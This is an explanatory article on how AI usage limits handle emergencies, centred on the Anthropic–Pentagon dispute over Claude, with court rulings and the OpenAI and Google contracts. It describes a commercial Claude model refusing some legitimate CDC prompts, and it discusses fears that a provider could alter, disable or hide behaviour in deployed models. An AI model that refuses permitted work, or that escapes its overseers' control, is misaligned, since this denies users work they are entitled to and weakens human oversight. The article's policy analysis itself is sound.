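# Emergency exceptions in AI usage limits: permission in advance or live approval by the provider

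## Usage limits and four ways to handle an emergency

A usage limit is a provider's rule against using its AI for a stated purpose. The companies behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT publish these rules for everyone and negotiate variants with large customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits anyone from using its Claude models to design weapons, disrupt power grids or water plants, or track people without their consent, among other things. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different limits with government customers to suit their public mission and legal powers.

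Rules of this kind assume ordinary conditions, in which a customer who finds a limit too tight can ask for a change and the provider can take weeks to answer. In an emergency, a hospital, a utility under cyberattack or an air-defence crew may need to use AI within hours or seconds in a way that the limit prohibits but that most people would later agree was right. The subject became urgent after a Pentagon official asked Anthropic's chief executive about missiles already flying toward the United States. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

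One way to avoid the problem is an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits. The provider then adds no prohibitions of its own that would need an emergency exception. Such a contract can still restate legal limits. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a provider might want this because an unlawful use would then also breach the agreement, giving the provider its own remedy. But the term covers only what the customer has promised, and the model may still refuse uses that the contract allows.

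### Contractual limits and technical safeguards

A contractual limit is only a promise by the customer. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms from March 2024 incorporated its acceptable use policy by reference, so customers who accepted the terms also promised to follow the policy and to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users did too (Anthropic, 2024). The contract does not technically prevent a customer from breaking that promise. A technical safeguard, which is either a refusal the provider has trained into the model or a filter around it, can block a use regardless of the contract. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, makes the same distinction between "policy-level restrictions" and "model-level safeguards".

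Many products have both technical and contractual limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes three layers on the commercial version of Claude: training that steers the model toward human values and intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has fewer safeguards. Its monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the military uses the model.

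A purely contractual limit does not stop the model from answering, so a customer who needs a forbidden use in an emergency can get it, but only by breaching the contract. Under its general policy, Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, or may throttle, suspend or terminate access. In US government contracting, the consequences can be even slower. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes enforcement there as mainly reactive, with money as the usual remedy and disputes that may end months or years after the contested use. If a contractual limit has no emergency clause, the customer can therefore still break it and argue later. This unwritten override is unreliable because the user has to guess whether the provider will forgive the breach, and a cautious user may not act. A provider that hosts the model can also suspend the account, so the customer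 could lose access during the emergency.

A technical safeguard leaves no such room, however good the customer's reasons. In 2025 a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, because the model's safeguards were meant for the general public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic then worked with outside partners and the government to enable uses that fitted the agency's mission and expertise. Nothing in the court record indicates that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

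What a contract permits can thus differ from what a model will do. Anthropic tells its users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents control over a technical "safety stack" as better protection than reliance on usage policies. This is plausible for misuse, since a filter can act before the harm occurs. Tillipman asks which prevails if the safety stack blocks a use that the contract permits. The contract language that OpenAI has published does not settle this. An emergency clause achieves nothing if a safeguard still blocks the use, so the provider also has to arrange in advance for the safeguard to allow it.

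### The four designs

Three questions separate the ways of handling an emergency: who decides, when, and what happens if the decision was wrong.

| Design | Who decides | When | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing carveout | Provider and customer set the conditions; the user applies them | Before the emergency | The parties rewrite bad conditions; a user who stretched good ones is in breach |
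| Break-glass procedure | The user alone | During the emergency | The user fails to justify the override and faces a penalty |
| After-the-fact review | The user acts; a reviewer judges | After the use | The reviewer imposes consequences, but cannot undo the use |
| Live sign-off | The provider or another outside authority | During the emergency, before the use | A wrong refusal leaves the emergency unmet; a wrong approval makes the approver partly responsible |

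A standing carveout is an exception, written in advance, that applies whenever its conditions are met, without anyone approving the particular use. For example, the hacking section of Anthropic's policy does not prohibit security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. OpenAI reasons similarly about the use of force in its principles for national security partnerships, where it says that people can exercise judgment by fixing the type of target, the duration and the area in advance, without deciding on every action of the system. Because no one approves each use, much depends on the wording. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier language on law enforcement, which had various exceptions for back-office and analytical tools, had occasionally caused difficulty.

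In a break-glass procedure, the user triggers the override alone, the system logs it, and the user must justify it later. This works only if someone with authority reads the log. OpenAI mentions audit logs in its principles as one possible aid to oversight in high-risk government deployments. On a system like Claude Gov, where the provider cannot see even the risk scores, the log's reader would have to work for the customer or a separate oversight body.

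After-the-fact review checks whether a use was justified, with consequences if it was not. Every break-glass procedure needs one, and a carveout can have one too. Review can also stand alone, with no special exception or override, so that the user simply acts and is held accountable afterward. OpenAI moved its developer business in this direction in 2022. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, from 25 October developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they complied with the rules. On 9 November the company also dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. These changes did not concern emergencies, but they involved the same tradeoff, in which users no longer wait but the provider may learn of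 a misuse only after it has begun.

Live sign-off is approval that the customer must get from the provider, or from another outside authority, before the use goes ahead. It differs from vetting, which can be completed before an emergency. Anthropic, for example, has programmes that let users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A customer approved before the emergency has something close to a standing carveout, while one who applies during it is seeking live sign-off, whatever the programme is called.

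### Notifying, consulting and needing consent

"Call us if there is an emergency" can mean that the customer must notify the provider, consult it, or get its consent. If the customer only has to notify the provider, it needs no answer and can send the notice before, during or after the event, depending on the clause. If it has to consult the provider, it must hear the provider's view before acting but still makes the decision itself. If it needs consent, it must wait for the provider to say yes, and only this arrangement is live sign-off.

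Legislation routinely distinguishes consultation and notice from consent. One US procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify the appropriate committees of Congress. These steps do not require the officials or the committees to agree. By contrast, Anthropic's policy forbids users to bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a user who asks for permission and gets no reply may not bypass them.

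If the provider doesn't answer the phone, a customer who only has to notify it may be able to leave a voicemail and go ahead. Whether a voicemail also satisfies a duty to consult depends on how long the contract requires the customer to keep trying, and a contract that doesn't specify this is likely to cause a dispute. If the customer needs consent, the use remains forbidden until the provider responds and agrees. The parties can agree that silence counts as approval after, say, ten minutes, but then the provider can refuse only within those ten minutes. Not wanting to give a provider a veto is therefore a good reason to object to a consent requirement, but it hardly applies to a duty to notify.

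### Whether there is time to ask

The response window is the time between recognising an emergency and the moment when action is too late. Engineers who assess the reliability of nuclear plant operators use a similar calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts the total time available from the reactor's shutdown. It then subtracts the delay before the operators receive a cue, the time they need to diagnose the problem and form a response, and the time they need to carry it out, which leaves the margin. The response window starts later, once the user has recognised the emergency.

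Live sign-off puts an outsider into this sequence. It can work only if

t(reach) + t(decide) + t(effect) ≤ W

where W is the response window, t(reach) is the time to get hold of someone with authority to approve, t(decide) is the time that person takes, and t(effect) is the time to put the decision into effect, including any change to a filter and the customer's own action.

Suppose an emergency must be handled within 90 seconds. With invented figures that are generous to live approval, getting the right person on the line and confirming the caller's identity takes 40 seconds, the decision takes 60, and putting it into effect takes 30. The total is 130 seconds, so the approval arrives 40 seconds too late. To meet the deadline, the provider would have to hear the facts, weigh them and answer in 20 seconds, which is too fast for the decision to be much of a check.

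With a six-hour window, the same procedure looks reasonable. Suppose the customer needs half an hour to reach a manager on call, the manager needs two hours with a lawyer and an engineer, and the change takes another hour. The total is three and a half hours, which leaves two and a half to spare. But on a holiday night it might take four hours to reach the manager, and the total would be seven hours, one too many. A provider that promises live approval therefore has to plan for the nights when managers are hardest to reach, and for a software flaw that makes many customers call at once.

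How long an approval takes to put into effect depends on the kind of limit. A purely contractual limit lifts as soon as the provider consents, but a refusal trained into the model remains. The court found that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model once it is deployed on the military's systems, and that changing one means training a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the military then test before approving it for operational use. That cannot be done within a six-hour window, so the provider's consent would not help unless the customer already had a suitable model.

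Even with enough time, Anthropic might make a bad decision. It cannot view the military's prompts, so anyone it put on call would rely largely on the caller's account, and more time would help only if the caller could share more.

The other three designs don't require an outsider to make a decision during the emergency. The provider and customer negotiate a carveout months earlier, and a reviewer examines a break-glass override the following week. But the user still needs time to act. If only 90 seconds are available, a carveout with a dozen conditions to verify can fail just as a phone call can.

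### Two errors

A usage limit can fail by blocking a justified use or by permitting an unjustified one. Without more information, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Whether to block or permit a requested use depends on the probability p that it is justified, the harm B from blocking a justified use, and the harm U from permitting an unjustified one. Blocking does p × B harm on average and permitting does (1 − p) × U, so permitting is better when p is greater than U / (U + B). If a wrong refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrong approval, permitting is better whenever p is above 10 percent. If the wrong approval does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 percent. Two parties can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still want different rules. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Tillipman quotes, puts the risks of moving too slowly above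 "the risks of imperfect alignment", which favors permission. Someone thinking of the surveillance of a whole population will give U far more weight.

The design affects how likely a request is to be a real emergency. An override that users can trigger without consequence will attract requests that are not emergencies, and a log with real penalties discourages them. Live sign-off can screen out unjustified requests when the provider has time and information, but when there is too little time, it blocks justified and unjustified uses alike. A carveout fails when it excludes emergencies its drafters did not foresee or allows uses that fit its wording but not its purpose. Review comes too late to prevent the use it examines. Tillipman makes the same point about a vendor's right to terminate, which the vendor exercises only after the conduct has occurred. Review therefore protects people mainly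 when it deters the next user or when someone can still repair the harm.

Deterrence can also stop users who are entitled to act. If they are unsure of the wording or afraid of the review, they may not use the model. This prevents a justified use without a refusal or a log entry, so a provider that counts only violations will miss this error.

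## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the missile-defence exception

The question about incoming missiles came up during a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military AI platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage limits with an "all lawful uses" term. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been in its military usage policy. That policy already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the dispute covered a small part of what the military might want to do.

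Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) They exchanged emails and draft contract language between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. Michael also met Anthropic's leaders on 4 December, and the two sides disagree about what Anthropic offered. An exception for missile defence in the contract would have given permission in advance, whereas an offer to consider exceptions by telephone would have required Anthropic's live approval.

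### Accounts of the December meeting

Michael has said that he tested the limits with examples, such as a swarm of drones attacking a military base, or a hypersonic missile approaching with 90 seconds for the military to act. On 24 March 2026, he said in a sworn declaration for Anthropic's lawsuit in the district court that its leaders had told the December meeting that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to seek authorisation for an exception to one of the limits.

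In February, people familiar with the administration had given Albergotti a milder version, in which Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation that Amodei had told officials to seek permission "patently false", and said every draft of the contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, answered Michael under oath. According to The Slop, a small news site, she denied that she or any other Anthropic employee had demanded authority to approve military operations.

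The Washington Post published another version the same week as Albergotti's. An official told the paper that the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile and that Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic denied this too.

| Account | What Anthropic offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Michael's declaration | The Pentagon would have to call in real time and seek authorisation for an exception | Sworn |
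| Administration side, in Albergotti | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack | Anonymous |
| Official quoted by the Washington Post | The Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out | Anonymous |
| Anthropic's side, in Albergotti | A carveout for missile defence, allowed in every draft | Anonymous sources and a spokesman |
| Heck's declaration | No demand for an approval role | Sworn |

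The accounts hostile to Anthropic describe different duties. Only Michael's sworn version clearly gives Anthropic a veto, because seeking authorisation means needing consent. Checking with someone may mean only consulting them, and "we'd work it out" could mean almost anything.

The press accounts also disagree about the date. Albergotti put the exchange in early December, which fits Michael's declaration, while the Washington Post put it in January. Michael may have asked the question twice, or someone may have misremembered. The type of missile affects how bad the alleged answer was. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a phone call but little for a considered decision. Michael's example allowed only 90 seconds, which is too short for a call to help.

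Both sides could be telling the truth about most of this. The spokesman denied that Amodei had told officials to ask permission to intercept missiles, while Michael's declaration, as the district court quotes it, concerns exceptions to the limits in general. Anthropic might have offered an exception for missiles and then, when Michael raised other emergencies, told him to call if he needed another. Heck's denial is harder to reconcile with this, unless she did not consider taking such a call an approval role.

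Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Michael first made the allegation in a memo of 2 March, writing that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He did not give a basis for it until three weeks later, when the Pentagon was defending a lawsuit. He was also the Pentagon's negotiator, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) notes that financial disclosures showed he held stock in xAI, a competitor. Anthropic had as much reason to prefer its own version. Its strongest claim is about the drafts, but they show only what the company put in writing, and someone may have said something different at the meeting.

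The district court had the emails and drafts in its record, and the judge found no evidence in that record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policy. She read Michael's declaration as describing an offer "to permit an exception" to that policy. On this reading, the phone call was a way to loosen a limit, and Anthropic had not asked for a separate power over operations. But a commander who needed the exception would still have had to wait for an answer.

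### From missiles to a veto

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped they were closer to discussing "your revised POV". Amodei kept the two limits. On 15 January he explained them in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", as The Next Web reports, and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of a 15 February email in which Amodei worried that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language.

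On 24 February Amodei and Heck met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Albergotti reports that Amodei repeated at the meeting that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. That was a clear answer on missiles, whatever Anthropic had said in December, but it did not settle the dispute. According to Heck's undisputed description, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

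Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

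The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." This suggests either that Michael did not believe Anthropic had insisted on approving operations in real time, or that Anthropic had since dropped the demand.

### Whether the limit covered missile defence

Anthropic's limit was on "lethal autonomous warfare", a phrase the district court used throughout its order without defining it. "Lethal" ordinarily refers to killing people. Nobody is aboard a hypersonic missile or a small attack drone, so a system that only shoots these down is arguably outside the limit, however autonomous it is. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has looser rules for some systems that defend against incoming attacks.

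But Albergotti's sources on Anthropic's side described a missile-defence carveout for "otherwise prohibited weapons", which suggests that the company thought it needed one. Caution is reasonable because an air-defence system can mistake an airliner for a missile, and an interceptor that hits its target can still drop debris on a town. A drafter would therefore do better to explicitly permit missile defence than to rely on how a commander interprets "lethal" during an attack.

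The harder cases are those that only resemble missile defence. For example, the best way to stop a second missile might be to destroy its launcher, which has a crew. Everyone involved might call this defence, but it would kill people, and if Claude chose the target without human involvement, the strike would be what Anthropic wanted to prevent. It is unclear whether a carveout for "missile defense and similar uses" would cover such a strike.

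The Next Web quotes an email in which Michael told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. This is largely true of equipment, since a missile that protects a base can often attack one. But Anthropic was limiting uses, and a contract can permit the use of Claude against an object in flight with nobody aboard, whatever weapon is used. Such a clause would have covered both of Michael's examples. It would not have covered the launcher and its crew, so his objection does show that a general exception for defence would be too vague.

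### Listing exceptions in advance

Michael's broader objection was that nobody can list every exception in advance. If Anthropic made an exception for missiles, he could ask about drones, and after that there would be something else neither side had thought of. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception."

Missile defence is a poor example of this problem. Once Michael had raised the case, it was no longer unforeseen, and the two sides had almost three months to write it into the contract. The same is true of the drone swarm. His objection concerns emergencies that nobody mentioned at the meeting. Anthropic could either refuse all exceptions for those or provide a way to make new ones. If it did tell Michael to call, the call was presumably meant for making new exceptions. That might have been reasonable for an emergency lasting days but not for one lasting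 90 seconds, and an offer that did not distinguish between the two would have deserved Michael's criticism.

A carveout can also describe a category instead of listing cases, as in "missile defense and similar uses." The military then has to decide under pressure whether a new case fits the category, and it risks a breach if it is wrong. Military lawyers already interpret general rules this way when they apply the law of war, so the difficulty does not by itself show that a usage limit is unworkable. But it does make a narrow limit easier to work with than a broad one, because a narrow limit needs fewer exceptions.

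Michael's solution was to have no limits beyond the law. In one email he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint that an AI company cannot sell to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". Having no limits beyond the law avoids the need to foresee exceptions, but it removes the protection in ordinary conditions, when there is time to ask Anthropic for approval. His examples support an emergency override that the military could use alone and justify afterward, but they do not support permitting lethal autonomous warfare when there is no emergency.

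They also have little to do with surveillance. None of the accounts of the December meeting describes an emergency exception to the limit on mass surveillance, and Amodei wanted to keep that limit because he considered the law inadequate. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with this in mind. In a later email he pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance, and objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

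### Limits based on reliability

Amodei's main argument against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, and mistakes could be grave. Anthropic based this judgment of Claude's reliability on its training and testing. The argument carries some weight because Anthropic knows things about its models that a customer may not. It also implies that Anthropic should relax the limit as its models improve.

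If Claude is too unreliable to fight autonomously, though, it is not obvious why Anthropic would trust it with missile defence. The most likely justification is that the errors have different consequences. Failing to fire at a real missile approaching a city could kill many thousands of people, while firing needlessly usually wastes an interceptor, so even a system with a fairly high error rate could be worth using. But firing needlessly at a group of people who may be civilians kills them. Anthropic could therefore permit missile defence and forbid autonomous attacks on people without claiming that Claude is more accurate at missile defence.

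A second difficulty is that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before approving it for operations, so it can discover that a model is not good enough for some purpose and decline to use it that way. A warning from the supplier is usually enough when the customer accepts a risk only for itself. But the people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake have not accepted the risk, which gives a supplier some reason to refuse even an informed customer. Besides reliability, Anthropic also said that supplying Claude without the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that a more reliable model would not remove.

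Calling Anthropic for approval during an attack would not make Claude more reliable. If Claude confuses missiles with decoys, it will still do so after Amodei approves its use. Someone at Anthropic might be able to warn the Pentagon about a known weakness, but the warning would be far more useful months earlier, when the military could test for the problem.

### What a call could have changed

Suppose the limit did cover missile defence, the contract had no carveout, and a missile was on its way. Claude was already running on military systems. As the district court found, the limit was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the military was using the model nor stop it. Claude would have kept working even if the military had called for permission and Anthropic had refused or not answered. Anthropic's consent would have affected only whether the use breached the contract.

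The breach could still have consequences. The military reached Claude through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and the partners were the ones who had agreed to the usage policy, so a violation might have caused trouble for a company such as Palantir, the defence software firm, as well as for the Pentagon. Anthropic could also have declined to supply the next model. A commander would hardly let a missile hit a city to avoid either result. But in a less clear emergency, such as a cyberattack that might or might not be the start of something worse, an officer told by a lawyer that a use was forbidden might well hesitate.

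Michael claimed that Anthropic had much more control than this. In his memo of 2 March, he wrote that the company could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. In a declaration of 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. If this had been true, the phone call would have given Anthropic a real veto, because it could have enforced a refusal while the missile was in the air.

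The government could not support the claim. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. By the time of his 24 March declaration, Michael was discussing only the risk in future versions of the model. The government later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in an updated version. The district court replied that the Pentagon tests new versions and controls when to deploy them.

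The concern about updates is more serious than the concern about a remote off switch, because Anthropic does decide how to train its next model, and a test can miss things. But training a model to refuse some military tasks adds a technical safeguard, and a phone call during an attack can't lift it. If the Pentagon feared this, the remedy was to agree beforehand on how the model should behave and to test how it responds to incoming missiles.

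Another incident made the Pentagon more suspicious. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern. The district court noted that Michael had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Asking about an operation afterwards is very different from demanding to approve it beforehand, but an official who already suspected that Anthropic wanted a veto could understandably read the question as confirmation.

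### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and each led to a separate case. The district court in San Francisco reviewed the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth announced on social media. It suspended these measures on 26 March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had violated the company's right to due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She also found that the Pentagon had failed to explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough.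 The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin rejected the argument because a contractual restriction, even an unreasonable one, is not sabotage, so she did not have to decide who was right about the meeting of 4 December. If Anthropic had openly asked for a phone call before every exception, her reading of the statute would still have protected it from the designation, though not from losing the contract.

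Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that the decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is the best version of the Pentagon's case, because it does not assume malice at Anthropic and would apply to a vague exception as well as to approval by phone.

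The other case went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which alone hears challenges to exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, although they called the questions "novel and difficult" (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

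On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that no bad motive is necessary, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated, and that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version.

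This reasoning does not depend on the alleged approval role. In Bot Mutiny's account, the majority relied on Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" and on its control over training. Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. A well-drafted exception for missile defence would probably not have changed the outcome, since Anthropic would still have refused that term.

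The majority also accepted a version of Michael's objection to exceptions. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, such as keeping Claude for some purposes and excluding it from others. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could prefer "making a clean break" to the delay and uncertainty of examining every possible use by every contractor.

The two courts also disagreed about urgency. The Pentagon had itself relied on an emergency exception in the 2018 law, skipping advance notice by claiming that the matter was urgent. Katsas held that the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic afterward. He added that any error under the statute was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and confirmed the decision in June. Lin, reviewing the parallel designation, found no evidence of urgency and would not assume that an earlier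 hearing would have made no difference.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeal ruling. She concluded from surrounding words in the law, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" requires deception. In her view, the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

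On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They argued that the Pentagon should have considered the specific risks of the two uses that Anthropic refused, Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case. In the meantime the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has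 set aside the one under § 3252.

### The Pentagon's exemptions from its own ban

The Pentagon also had to provide for emergencies in its own rule. In early March its chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors. CBS News reported that month that the order let a unit apply to keep using the products for mission-critical work if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan for reducing the risk.

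This is case-by-case approval by a Pentagon office instead of a supplier. That answers Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, but it does not make the procedure faster. A unit that foresees its need can apply during the 180 days and receive, in effect, a standing exception. A commander who discovers the need with 90 seconds left would have to ask the chief information officer's staff for permission, and neither they nor Anthropic could review a risk plan in that time.

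## Other AI providers: "all lawful uses" contracts and vetted access

The term that Anthropic refused became standard Pentagon policy while the two sides were still negotiating. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told officials to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war", which would leave little use for contract exceptions that apply only in emergencies.

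Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Replacing models often makes it harder to plan around their technical safeguards, because a new model may refuse a request that the previous one answered. A unit that has tested how a model responds to an incoming missile would have to repeat the test with each new version.

The memorandum deals mainly with contract terms. It does not settle whether a provider may keep a filter that blocks a lawful use, and OpenAI and Google have accepted different terms on this point.

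### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes". Under the wording OpenAI published, the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

This limit incorporates the Pentagon's own rules, including their exceptions. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Because the directive has looser rules for some defences against incoming attacks, OpenAI's limit is probably looser there too. A commander facing the hypersonic missile in Michael's example would need to know the Pentagon's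 rules, which commanders should know anyway, but would have no contractual reason to call OpenAI.

However, the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes will not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence on human control refers to Pentagon policy without a date. Hegseth's memorandum also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not found in statute, which might include parts of the directive.

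The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael about strengthening it. The two sides had agreed on new language by 3 March but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The addition prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

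The added language has no exception for emergencies. If the NSA wanted the model's help to stop a terrorist plot, it would first have to negotiate a contract. For uses elsewhere in the department, a lawyer might argue that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", bring in the emergency provisions of surveillance law. Another could answer that those words only list the laws the limit is meant to respect, a dispute the parties could have settled with one sentence in the contract.

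OpenAI kept much more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models in the cloud and has "full discretion" over its own filters, which it can update to check that the Pentagon respects its limits. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

In an emergency, then, OpenAI could be a greater obstacle than Anthropic, even though OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. One of OpenAI's filters could block a lawful request while the missile was in the air, whereas Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. OpenAI's full contract might contain a remedy, but The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government was releasing it.

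The cleared engineers might shorten the delay because they are easier to reach than a manager on call and can be told classified facts that Anthropic's staff would have had to take on trust. But OpenAI has not explained what it means for its researchers to be "in the loop". If they can lift a block, the Pentagon has something close to live approval on site, but if they only study how the models behave, they are no help during an attack.

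OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, and its contract provides the model through the cloud instead. This is a sensible way to prevent one kind of misuse, but a base whose communications fail under attack loses the model for every purpose, including permitted ones.

### Google and xAI

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), while some of its researchers protested. The deal amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon's software send requests to Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Information made the terms public. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of them, both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without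 appropriate human oversight and control".

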